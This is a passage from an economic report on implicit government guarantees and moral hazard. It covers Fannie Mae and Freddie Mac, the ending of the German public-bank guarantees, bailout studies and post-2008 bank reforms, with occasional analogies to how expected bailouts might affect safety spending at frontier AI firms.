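Congress chartered Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to keep money flowing into home loans. Both came to have private shareholders but kept their federal charters, and investors call them government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs. They buy mortgages from banks and other lenders, who can then lend the money again. They do not lend to home buyers themselves.

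*The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) explains that the companies made money in two ways. They pooled mortgages and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which pay out what the homeowners pay in, and charged a monthly fee for guaranteeing to pay the investors if homeowners defaulted. They also borrowed money to buy mortgages and securities, which earned more interest than the companies paid on their debt. By 2007 they owned or guaranteed 40% of the country's single-family mortgage debt, up from 7% in 1981.

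The companies' promise to the holders of their securities was an ordinary contract. Investors believed that the government implicitly guaranteed both that promise and the companies' own bonds.

### Why investors disregarded the disclaimers

Passmore (2005), in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Board, lists what led investors to expect support:

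- The government set housing goals for the companies, so they were carrying out public policy.
- The Treasury gave them a line of credit, and the Federal Reserve handled payments for them as it does for the government.
- Their securities had the official status of "agency" debt.
- They were exempt from some taxes, from the usual registration of securities, and from rules that limit how much of one company's debt a bank may hold.
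- They were very large, and their history suggested that help would come. By Frame and colleagues' account, the government had already assisted troubled GSEs twice.

None of this was a promise. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, the Treasury could buy at most $2.25 billion of each company's debt. The two companies together owed about $1.4 trillion in the early 2000s, so the credit line covered roughly 0.3% of their debt. Investors valued the credit line as a sign of what the Treasury would do in an emergency.

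In September and October 2003 the Treasury Secretary, John Snow, told Congress that there was no implicit guarantee. But the companies were politically powerful, and their defenders portrayed serious reform as an attack on home ownership. Congress had also left the government without a way to act on Snow's denial, because the companies were exempt from the bankruptcy code and, until July 2008, their regulator had no legal procedure for dividing losses among shareholders and creditors. Some officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted such a procedure so that bondholders would fear losses, but many legislators worried that it would make mortgages more expensive.

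### How much the belief was worth, and to whom

Studies cited by Frame and colleagues found that the companies borrowed at rates 20 to 40 basis points lower than their own finances justified. Congress never voted on this subsidy, and it appeared in no budget. CBO director Crippen (2001) testified in *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs* that it was worth $10.6 billion to the two companies in 2000. Home buyers received $6.7 billion of that through lower mortgage rates, and the companies kept the other $3.9 billion. By 2003 the total had grown to $19.9 billion, of which the companies and their shareholders kept $6.3 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie and Freddie federal subsidies soar*. The companies largely controlled the size of the subsidy, because every additional dollar they borrowed came at the subsidised rate.

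Passmore's estimates look very different:

| | CBO, for 2000 | Passmore, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What the total covers | Debt and securities added in one year, plus that year's exemptions | All debt and securities over the next 25 years, plus exemptions |
| Total subsidy | $10.6bn | $149bn |
| Savings for home buyers | $6.7bn | $33bn |
| Kept by the companies or their shareholders | $3.9bn | $79bn after tax |
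| Advantage on the companies' debt | 41 basis points | About 40 basis points |
| Reduction in mortgage rates | 25 basis points | About 7 basis points |

The totals differ mainly because the CBO treated the subsidy like a yearly grant from Congress, while Passmore wanted to know how much it added to the value of the companies' shares. Passmore therefore projected their borrowing 25 years ahead and discounted the savings to a present value. Most of the money that reached neither home buyers nor shareholders went back to the government in tax.

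The disagreement over who benefited is more serious. Both estimates start from the gap between rates on mortgages the companies could buy and rates on "jumbo" mortgages, which were too large for them. The CBO attributed the gap to the subsidy, after a small adjustment. Passmore relied on research that allowed for other differences between the two groups of borrowers. Someone borrowing slightly more than the companies' limit could usually get a cheaper loan by borrowing slightly less, so people who still choose the larger loan may differ from other borrowers in ways that also raise their rates. If Passmore's projection had used a rate cut of 25 basis points instead of 7, the benefit to home buyers would, by simple proportion, have been about $125 billion, or most of the subsidy.

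Passmore's adjustment makes the lower figure a more convincing measure of the guarantee's effect, though the margin of error is wide, with plausible cuts in mortgage rates ranging from about 3 to 11 basis points. The two estimates also treat mortgage-backed securities differently. The CBO valued the companies' advantage there at 30 basis points. Passmore objected that this was more than the entire fee they charged, about 20 basis points, and counted an average of only 3 as subsidy.

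Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac disputed the CBO's work. They sometimes argued that they received no subsidy, because the government paid them nothing and had accepted no liability. Crippen replied that other financial firms would gladly have paid for the same privileges. The companies also said they borrowed cheaply partly because they were efficient. The CBO conceded that it had no evidence either way and had not allowed for efficiency in its estimate. Doing so could have lowered the estimate somewhat, but it's hard to see how efficiency could explain most of the gap in borrowing costs between the companies and large, sophisticated banks. In Passmore's middle case, the subsidy made up 66% of the companies' market value, and it was never below 44% in the main range of estimates.

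### How cheap debt supported thin capital

Lenders who expected a rescue had little reason to demand much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs the first losses. The law required capital equal to only 2.5% of the assets the two companies held and 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for outside investors.

Cheap debt made thin capital very profitable. Suppose a company holds $100 of mortgages, funded by $2.50 from shareholders and $97.50 of debt. A funding advantage of 40 basis points saves it 39 cents a year, and that saving alone gives shareholders a return of almost 16% before tax. If shareholders had to put up $9, the company would borrow $91 and save 36 cents, a return of only 4%. Passmore estimated that without the subsidy the companies would have needed capital of 8% to 10% of their assets, more than double what they had. They would also have held far fewer mortgages themselves.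 The estimate is rough because it assumes the companies would have come to earn the same returns as large banks with similar risk.

Their regulator could not change the legal minimum for capital. It imposed capital surcharges after accounting scandals in 2003 and 2004, but lowered them in early 2008. By then investors had stopped buying new mortgage securities from private issuers, and the government wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to fill the gap. In the year to June 2008, the two companies lost $14.2 billion while taking on more than $600 billion of additional mortgage risk. Their combined capital was then about 1% of their exposure, so even a small rise in defaults could wipe it out.

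Frame and colleagues partly blame moral hazard. There is fairly direct evidence that the guarantee helped the companies operate with little capital, but their move into riskier mortgages probably had other causes too. They were competing with investment banks that packaged subprime loans, the government had raised its targets for lending to poorer households, and few people expected house prices to fall nationwide.

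### The rescue of September 2008

By mid-July 2008 the companies' shares had fallen below $10, from between $25 and $30 in April, and bondholders were asking the government whether it would protect them. Henry Paulson, now Treasury Secretary, asked Congress for temporary power to invest unlimited sums in the companies. He hoped that having this power would calm investors so that he wouldn't need to use it. The CBO put the expected cost at $25 billion, an average that included the possibility of spending nothing. Congress agreed at the end of July, and Paulson used the power within six weeks.

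On 6 September the companies' new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship. It took over the powers of their directors and shareholders to keep the companies operating, and replaced their chief executives and boards. The Treasury agreed to provide cash whenever either company's debts exceeded its assets, at first up to $100 billion each. In return it received preferred shares that paid 10% a year and ranked ahead of all existing shares, along with the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock.

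Every lender got paid, including the holders of subordinated debt, who had agreed to be paid after other lenders if money ran short. Frame and colleagues think the government might have done better to let these holders lose money, because there was little of this debt and a loss would have warned lenders to similar firms. Common shares, worth about $60 a year earlier, soon traded below $1. The older preferred shares also lost nearly all their value, and several small banks that owned them got into difficulty.

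The government could have used a new procedure, receivership, to impose losses on creditors. But the companies' debt and securities came to around $5 trillion, much of it held by banks that were already short of capital. Foreign governments and central banks held almost $1 trillion. Officials also feared that a default would make investors doubt Treasury bonds, because so many regarded the companies' securities as government obligations, and so the belief in a guarantee became a reason to honour it. Chari and Kehoe's argument that a government will not keep a promise to stand aside is especially strong here, because investors had built up their holdings expecting the government to step in.

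Investors had not been completely sure of a rescue, though. On the first trading day after the announcement, the spread on Fannie Mae's five-year debt fell by about 30 basis points. It should have moved very little if investors had been certain.

The companies drew $187.5 billion from the Treasury between 2008 and 2011. In 2012 the Treasury changed the terms to take essentially all their profits, and shareholders sued, arguing that the change was unlawful. By the end of 2014 the Treasury had received $225.5 billion in dividends. Frame and colleagues argue that the excess of dividends over draws was not a profit for the public, because the Treasury had taken an enormous risk that private investors would have charged heavily for, had never collected the fee it was entitled to for its commitment, and had helped the companies earn those profits through its support.

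As at Continental Illinois, the rescue saved creditors while shareholders lost almost everything. But those losses fell on whoever owned the shares in 2008. People who had sold a few years earlier kept what the guarantee had added to the price.

### From denial to an announced guarantee

Paulson described conservatorship as a "time out" while politicians decided what to do with the companies. It has lasted 18 years. In 2019, according to the Congressional Budget Office, the Treasury recommended letting them rebuild capital as a step towards full private ownership. Fannie Mae had a net worth of $116.5 billion in June 2026, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its directors still owe their duties only to the FHFA, not to the shareholders.

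In May 2025 President Trump said he was working on selling shares in both companies to the public. Reuters' *Trump says US to retain oversight, guarantees in Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2025) quotes his promise that the government "will keep its implicit GUARANTEES". Matt Levine's column *Fannie and Freddie Get a Guarantee* (2025) called this "a very funny way to do financial regulation". The president's announcement made the guarantee less implicit, but a social media post creates no legal obligation and cannot bind the next president. If the companies returned to private ownership on those terms, their lenders would again have to judge whether the government would rescue them, this time with a president's statement and the 2008 rescue as evidence.

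Existing shareholders might gain little from such a change. *Investors face major losses if Fannie Freddie conservatorships end* (2025), an article on the property news site GlobeSt, reports a CBO estimate that the Treasury could recover $206 billion by putting the companies through receivership, about $36 billion more than by ending conservatorship without it. Receivership could leave private shareholders with nothing.

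The sale has not happened. *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table* (Wolak, 2026) reported in June that the president was still considering it. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that he expected to deal with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026) had described the effort as a failure.

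The denials before 2008 did not remove the expectation of a rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed at a discount for years while every prospectus disclaimed government support. When investors stopped buying private mortgage securities in 2007, nearly four years after Snow's testimony, they kept buying the two companies' securities. The disclaimers were accurate about the law, but investors cared about what officials would do in a crisis.

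Frontier AI firms have no congressional charter and no equivalent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's credit line or housing goals, so official denials of an AI bailout may be easier to believe. But a firm can become very large, or essential to public policy, without a charter. In early 2008 the government was asking Fannie and Freddie to take on more of the mortgage market as their losses mounted, which made it even harder to let them fail.

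## German public banks: risk-taking when guarantees ended

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac moved into riskier mortgages before their rescue, but the guarantee was only one of several possible reasons. The effect of a guarantee is easier to isolate when it ends on a known date, for reasons unrelated to the firms' health. Something close to this happened in Germany in July 2001, when the government agreed to withdraw the guarantees behind several hundred public banks.

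### The guarantees and the agreement to end them

Most German public banks are savings banks owned by local governments. They take deposits from households and lend to people and small businesses in their area. In 2001 there were also 11 Landesbanken, larger regional banks that the states and savings banks owned jointly. Landesbanken lend to bigger companies and raise much of their money by selling bonds.

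Two legal duties protected both. Under *Anstaltslast*, the public owner had to give its bank enough money to stay in business. Under *Gewährträgerhaftung*, the owner had to pay the bank's creditors if the bank's own assets ran out. These guarantees were explicit, whereas investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to guess at the government's intentions. The Landesbanken had top credit ratings.

Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and other private banks complained to the European Commission in 1999 that this was unfair, according to DW's *German Banks Lose State Backing* (2005). The Commission decided that the guarantees broke EU rules on state aid, and on 17 July 2001 the German authorities agreed to end them. The European Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002) gives the terms:

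| When the bank took on the debt | Does the guarantee still apply? |
|---|---|
| By 18 July 2001 | Yes, with no time limit |
| From then until 18 July 2005 | Only if the debt falls due by the end of 2015 |
| After 18 July 2005 | No |

Less than two weeks before the agreement, which gave the Landesbanken a four-year transition, Agence Europe's *European Banking Federation vigorously opposes ten year transition period for Landesbanken* (2001) reported that the federation wanted no transition and believed the Landesbanken were pressing for ten years.

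### Why this is better evidence than comparing large and small banks

Large banks differ from small ones in many ways besides their chance of a rescue. In Germany, economists could instead compare the same public banks before and after their guarantees ended, and with private and cooperative banks that never had them. Most studies of guarantees look at ones that governments granted during a crisis, which was itself changing how banks lent. The German public banks lost theirs in a fairly calm period because competitors had complained, not because the banks had made losses.

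The savings banks also had the advantage of being small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Lenders might still expect a government to rescue a giant bank even after it withdrew the bank's legal guarantee. They had less reason to expect a rescue for a small-town savings bank, although deposit insurance and the savings banks' own support funds remained in place.

The experiment was imperfect because the banks had some warning. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) describes the agreement as very sudden, but the lobbying over a transition period shows that both sides already thought the guarantees might end. Savings banks could have hurried to make risky loans beforehand, which would make their later lending look cautious by comparison.

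### Savings banks became more careful

In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) studied 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. The savings banks' association gave them the financial statements of nearly 88,000 business customers, most of them small or medium-sized firms. They used these to calculate each borrower's Z-score, an index that combines five financial ratios, such as profits relative to assets. A higher score means the borrower is less likely to go bankrupt.

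In a 2012 draft of the study, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.7% higher once the guarantees were being phased out, and the average loan was 17.5% smaller. Borrowers also paid 88 basis points more in interest, despite being safer. A 2010 draft gave almost the same figures for Z-scores and loan sizes but a rise in interest of only 46 basis points, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Savings banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and became stricter with new ones, even though a German recession in 2002 and 2003 should have made the average applicant riskier. The results held when Gropp and colleagues excluded 2000 and 2001, when a last-minute rush would have had the most effect.

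These borrower figures compare savings banks only with their own past, because Gropp and colleagues had no customer records from other banks. They did compare savings banks with 877 private, cooperative and other banks by measuring each bank's cushion, meaning its capital and average profits, against the normal yearly swing in its returns. For a typical savings bank, the cushion grew from about 24 times a normal swing to about 40 times, while in the comparison group it shrank from about 71 times to 37.

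Savings banks became much safer relative to other banks, but more than half of the relative change, measured in logarithms as in the study, came from the other banks getting riskier. If the recession hurt private banks more than savings banks for reasons unrelated to the guarantee, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of ending it. The improvement in the savings banks' own borrowers is harder to explain this way.

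Gropp and colleagues also examined bond prices in the 12 weeks before and after the agreement. The average spread on 81 savings bank bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points, while the spread on 112 bonds from other banks fell from 108 to 106. They interpret this as investors seeing a greater risk of default. However, the savings bank bonds were already trading before the agreement and kept their guarantee until maturity, so it is odd that their spread moved at all. Investors may not have understood the terms, which the two sides only spelled out the following February, or may have worried about how promptly a town would pay. The rise of six basis points is therefore weak evidence of what lenders would charge a savings bank with no guarantee.

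### Landesbanken took more risk

Fischer and colleagues found the opposite at the Landesbanken. They examined 1,578 loans to German companies from 1997 to 2008, nearly all of them syndicated (made by several banks together). A Landesbank helped lead about a quarter of the deals.

Before July 2001, companies borrowing from Landesbanken were about as risky as those borrowing from other banks. Afterwards the Landesbank borrowers' average Z-score fell by 0.52 relative to the others', meaning they had become riskier by comparison. (The savings bank figure uses a slightly different version of the index, so the two are not comparable.) The interest spread on Landesbank loans also fell, by 54 basis points relative to other banks' loans, although riskier borrowers should pay more. The Landesbanken kept a slightly larger share of each loan on their own books than before, so they were not just passing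 the risk to someone else.

The change was greatest at the banks whose credit ratings depended most on the guarantee. Fischer and colleagues compared Landesbanken whose ratings dropped by four or more notches when the guarantee ended in 2005 with the rest. After July 2001, the first group lent to riskier borrowers than the second and charged them about 50 basis points less, relative to the earlier gap between the two groups.

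The Landesbanken sold guaranteed bonds while they still could. Sales peaked in the first half of 2005 and then fell back almost to their old level. Bayern LB issued 14 times as much public debt in the four transition years as in the two years before the agreement, and Sachsen LB almost 16 times as much. Because the transition period was twice as long, the yearly pace may have been about seven times as high at Bayern LB and almost eight times as high at Sachsen LB. The banks with the largest expected downgrades borrowed the most.

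Some of the money probably went into American mortgages. By 2006 Landesbanken sponsored 8.4% of the world's asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that special investment vehicles issued to buy mortgage securities and other assets. One vehicle run by Sachsen LB held $11.4 billion of assets, of which shareholders had funded only 0.3%. From 2007 several Landesbanken needed bailouts.

The loans are better evidence of the guarantee's effect than these investments. The Landesbanken already had 6% of the commercial paper market in 2000, and banks around the world were expanding in it. IKB, a German bank that was not a Landesbank, had even more exposure relative to its capital than Sachsen LB.

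### How the same agreement could have opposite effects

A guarantee takes away lenders' reason to charge a reckless bank higher interest. But cheap borrowing also raises the bank's future profits, which gives it more to lose by failing. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's franchise value.

The 2001 announcement that the guarantees would end immediately reduced the Landesbanken's franchise value, because their cheap funding was now expected to end. Lenders had no reason to become stricter until 2005, since they could still buy guaranteed bonds. During those four years, the Landesbanken had less to lose by taking risks, and doing so did not raise their borrowing costs.

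In a made-up example, a bank can make a batch of risky loans that has a 95% chance of earning it an extra €40 million and a 5% chance of bankrupting it. If the bank fails, it loses its franchise value, and its lenders lose €500 million unless a guarantor repays them. The managers care about the bank's profits and survival but not about the cost to taxpayers.

| | Franchise value | Expected gain from the loans | Expected loss of franchise value | Makes the loans? |
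|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesbank, permanent guarantee | €1,000m | €38m | €50m | No |
| Landesbank, guarantee about to end | €600m | €38m | €30m | Yes |
| Landesbank, no guarantee | €600m | €13m | €30m | No |
| Savings bank, guarantee | €600m | €38m | €30m | Yes |
| Savings bank, no guarantee | €600m | €13m | €30m | No |

Without a guarantee, lenders charge enough extra interest to cover their expected loss of €25 million, so the gain falls from €38 million to €13 million. The savings bank in the table keeps the same franchise value because its profits come from local customers and insured deposits rather than from cheap bonds. It therefore takes less risk when the guarantee ends, while the Landesbank at first takes more.

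This probably explains much of the difference, but the timing does not fit perfectly. Savings banks had already become more careful by 2003, when they could still issue guaranteed debt. Fischer and colleagues also cite the German government's council of economic advisers, which expected the change to have little direct effect on savings banks because insured deposits supplied most of their funding. Pressure from lenders therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Managers and local politicians may also have reacted to the prospect of bankruptcy, which the law had previously ruled out.

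The Landesbanken also did not return to the caution that the third row of the table would suggest. Their loans remained unusually cheap after 2005. They had stockpiled money borrowed under the guarantees, and they were still large and state-owned, so lenders could reasonably keep expecting the states to rescue them.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow a long transition when they withdraw a guarantee. A short transition would limit the borrowing, but the loss of franchise value would be just as large. A government could also restrict new guaranteed debt during the transition, or require more capital as the end date approaches.

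### Other tests of whether a rescue encourages risk

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, asked whether German banks took more risk when they had better reason to expect a rescue. Because rescues go to weak banks, a correlation between bailouts and risk would not show that expecting a rescue leads banks to take more risk. Dam and Koetter therefore used regional politics as a factor that could make a rescue more likely without making the bank itself riskier.

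*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), an earlier version, describes the method in detail. Dam and Koetter first looked at banks that had got into trouble between 1995 and 2006, and estimated how the chance of a rescue depended on factors such as whether the state was holding an election and how often banks there had received help before. Rescues were less common around elections. They then used these results to predict the chance of rescue for every bank, including healthy ones, and tested whether banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often.

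In the published version, raising the expectation of rescue from one standard deviation below the average to one above increased the yearly chance of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%, a relative increase of more than 40%. In the 2011 version, the chance of distress rose from 6.2% to 9.9%, and the chance of rescue rose from about 38% to 89%.

Insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, rather than the government, carried out the rescues, so the result suggests that a firm may take more risk whoever it expects to save it. That depends on the assumption that regional politics affects banks only through the chance of a rescue, which is open to doubt. A state where banks have often needed saving might also have a weak economy or lax supervisors, although Dam and Koetter tried to adjust for both. They also found that warnings from supervisors did not weaken the effect of an expected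 rescue, but measures aimed directly at a bank's managers did, and penalties did to a lesser extent.

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, studied American banks that applied to the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's 2008 bailout fund, and compared those whose applications succeeded with similar banks that did not get the money. The government might have favoured certain banks for reasons connected with risk, so they also used each bank's political connections, which depended partly on its location, to isolate approvals that had little to do with its finances.

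Banks that received the money made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. In *Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?*, a summary of an earlier draft, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) reported that these banks put 6.2% more of their investments into riskier securities than comparable banks did, and that their risk of default rose by 24%. They did not lend significantly more, though encouraging lending was one of the programme's main aims.

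*Bailed out banks issued riskier loans* (2011), a University of Michigan press release, reports that the average ratio of capital to assets at these banks rose from about 10% to 11%. But they had replaced safer assets with riskier ones in the same regulatory category, which the capital rules treated alike, so supervisors could easily have missed the change. The study cannot fully separate the effect of expecting future help from the effect of receiving cash, since a bank with new capital can take more risk even if it expects no second bailout.

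### Risky loans and rare accidents

These studies all measure financial risk, such as the quality of a bank's borrowers, the swings in its profits or its chance of needing support. Banks earn more interest from risky borrowers, and loans that go bad usually do so within a few years. Researchers can therefore observe thousands of outcomes and see whether banks have changed their behaviour.

A frontier AI firm deciding how thoroughly to test a model faces a different choice. Carelessness may save it money or time, but the disaster it risks could be so rare that past accidents would not show whether the firm had become more careless. Suppose each of 452 firms had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 11 years, the length of the savings bank study, they would cause about five on average. Halving the risk would lower the average to between two and three, a difference that could easily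 be due to chance. Five AI developers observed for ten years would most likely cause none at either level of risk.

The German results therefore support the claim that managers respond to who will bear a loss, but they do not show how much an expected rescue would change spending on AI safety. The effect could be smaller than it was at the banks, because engineers and executives have personal reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which a loan officer approving a doubtful mortgage does not have. It could also be smaller if lenders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, since they would then put little pressure on either, even without an expected rescue.

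### Why a rescue for one firm can make its rivals take more risk

The evidence for an effect on the protected firm itself is also less consistent than the German and American studies suggest. In *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011) used the credit ratings of banks in OECD countries to estimate which ones investors expected governments to save. They found no sign that expected support made banks take more risk, except at publicly owned ones. Savings banks and Landesbanken are publicly owned, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of private companies. Dam and Koetter's sample and the American banks are important here because they include private firms.

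The three researchers did find a strong effect on the protected banks' competitors. For each bank, they calculated the share of its market held by rivals that investors expected the government to save. Banks took more risk when that share was higher.

In *Banks without Parachutes*, Hakenes and Schnabel give a theoretical explanation. A bank that can count on a rescue expands and competes harder for deposits. Its unprotected rivals must then pay savers more, which shrinks their profit margins. Because they have less to lose by failing, they take more risk.

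The German comparison group loosely fits this account. Other banks became riskier after 2001, just as the Landesbanken were using guaranteed money to lend at unusually low rates. But the recession could also explain the increase in risk, and if competition from guaranteed savings banks had been hurting other banks before 2001, it should have eased when the savings banks pulled back.

The evidence for the competitor effect comes only from banks, so applying it to AI is an inference. If lenders expected the state to save one developer but not its rival, the favoured firm could borrow cheaply to buy more computing power, hire away researchers or cut its prices. With lower future profits to protect, the rival would have more reason to release a model before finishing the safety tests.

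The hypothetical firm at the start of this report had $300 billion to lose and would buy its safety precaution only if it had more than $240 billion at stake. If competition from a protected rival cut its equity by $70 billion, it would have only $230 billion to lose and would stop buying the precaution, even if no one expected this firm to be rescued.

The strength of this effect would depend on whether cheap borrowing is a real advantage in AI. A rival with a wealthy parent company, or with investors willing to accept years of losses, might be barely affected. A developer that has to borrow for its own data centres, and that lenders do not expect the state to save, would be much more exposed.

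## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: the post-2008 reforms tested

Germany could end its public banks' guarantees by agreement because they were written into law. Lenders also expected governments to rescue large private banks, but no law promised this, so there was nothing to repeal. After the 2008 crisis, governments instead tried to make these banks less likely to fail and to prepare a way to handle a failure that would leave the losses with investors. With a workable alternative, officials might be able to refuse a rescue. The reforms faced serious tests in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in California and Credit Suisse came close to failing in Switzerland.

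### Capital surcharges

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation, publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks face a capital surcharge, which means they must have more shareholder funding than other banks. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe holdings such as government bonds count for little or nothing. The Basel Committee's international rules require about 7% for an ordinary bank, and the surcharge adds 1 to 3.5 percentage points.

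The surcharge depends on a score with five equally weighted categories: the bank's size, its ties to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. In each category, regulators work out the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks. They then average the five shares and express the result in hundredths of a percentage point. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the membership of each group, or bucket, in the list of 25 November 2026:

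| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

Suppose a bank accounts for 4% of the sample's total size, 3% of the ties between financial firms, 5% of the hard-to-replace services, 2% of the complexity and 3% of the cross-border business. The average is 3.4%, which gives a score of 340 and a surcharge of 2%. If the bank cut its share of the complexity to 1.4%, its score would fall to 328 and its surcharge to 1.5%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $5 billion less capital.

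Banks therefore gain by becoming less dangerous to others, or by just looking less dangerous on the day regulators measure them. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a US Federal Reserve (Fed) staff memo, recommend averaging some of the measurements over the year instead of taking them at year-end. They would also cut the steps in US surcharges from half a point to a tenth of a point, so that a small change in score could no longer save a bank billions.

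The Fed justifies the size of the surcharge by comparing expected harm. If *p* is the yearly chance that a bank fails and *H* is the harm its failure would do to everyone else, a large bank should have enough capital that

**p(large bank) × H(large bank) = p(ordinary bank) × H(ordinary bank)**

A bank whose failure would do four times as much harm should therefore be a quarter as likely to fail. Nobody can measure these harms with much confidence, so regulators use the score as a proxy. But they can apply the method without knowing whether lenders expect a rescue, which economists have found hard to establish.

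Large US banks also calculate a second score and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The second score replaces the category for hard-to-replace services with one for short-term borrowing from professional lenders, who are often the first to withdraw their money. It also measures a bank against fixed dollar amounts instead of an industry total, so scores tend to rise with inflation and economic growth even if the bank's relative importance stays the same. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) puts the average surcharge of the listed US banks at 2.7%.

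### Debt that must absorb losses

A surcharge makes failure less likely, but a big enough loss can still use up all the shareholders' money. The FSB therefore requires the banks on its list to issue long-term bonds that regulators can write off or turn into shares, which is called a bail-in. Capital and these bonds together must equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, and at least 6.75% of a broader measure of the bank's size that ignores risk. The surcharge and other capital buffers are added to the 18%.

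Here is how a bail-in could work at a made-up bank that loses $90 billion:

| $ billions | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 910 | 910 |
| Deposits and short-term debt | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 70 | −20 | 60 |

The loss wipes out the $70 billion of equity and leaves the bank owing $20 billion more than it owns. Regulators cancel the old shares, write off $20 billion of the bonds and convert the other $60 billion into new shares. The bank stays open, with its deposits untouched and equity of 6.6% of its assets. Its former bondholders now own it. If their shares are worth their book value, they have lost a quarter of their money. Without the bonds, the state would have had to put in $80 billion to reach the same position.

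If bondholders believe regulators would do this, they will charge a careless bank more interest, as they would if they expected no rescue.

The bonds have to be long term, because short-term lenders would withdraw their money before the bail-in. International rules also discourage large banks from buying one another's loss-absorbing bonds, because a bail-in that passed losses to other banks would recreate the danger regulators feared at Continental Illinois.

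But a bail-in does not supply cash. The bank in the table still owes $850 billion, and customers could withdraw much of that within days if they doubted that regulators had found all the losses. The central bank would then have to lend to it until confidence returned, so even a successful bail-in may need public money for a while.

### Living wills and the Orderly Liquidation Authority

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest US banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system, including which businesses it would sell and how its subsidiaries would keep getting cash and computer services.

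If the Fed and the FDIC jointly reject a bank's plan and the bank does not fix it, they can demand more capital, limit the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, and for some months the regulators barred the bank from buying non-bank companies or setting up new international units.

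If bankruptcy looks too dangerous, the act's Orderly Liquidation Authority allows the Treasury Secretary to appoint the FDIC as receiver for a failing financial company instead. For a bank's parent company, this requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's, and the Secretary must consult the president. The FDIC must remove the managers responsible for the failure, and it cannot pay shareholders until it has paid every other claim in full. The authority doesn't cover insured banks, because the FDIC already had a procedure for them.

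The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the company running. In the first 30 days it can generally borrow up to 10% of the company's assets, which would be $100 billion for a company with $1 trillion. After that, the limit is 90% of the value of the assets available for repayment.

The FDIC repays this loan by selling the company's assets. If the sales do not raise enough, creditors who received more than they would have got in a liquidation generally have to return the excess, and other large financial companies pay the rest. The act states that taxpayers shall bear no losses.

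No government has yet used this authority. On paper it protects the public well, but it gives companies little additional reason to take care. They pay no premium in advance, and the company that caused the loss is already in liquidation when the bill comes due, so its surviving competitors pay, including the careful ones.

### The FSB's verdict in 2021

The FSB evaluated the surcharges, loss-absorbing debt, resolution rules and closer supervision. According to its press release (FSB, 2021), the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and had benefited society overall. Measures of moral hazard had moved in the right direction, which suggested that investors found the reforms credible. The FSB added in its final report that the side effects had been minor but some gaps remained.

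The finding on credibility relied on the kind of market evidence discussed earlier for large US banks, which suggests that expectations of rescue have weakened but not disappeared. The press release also described the Covid-19 pandemic as a test. Banks came through it, but governments spent so much supporting households and companies in 2020 that no bank on the FSB's list reached the point of failure, so officials never had to choose between the new procedures and a rescue.

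### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served start-ups and their investors. Its deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-dated, government-backed bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds.

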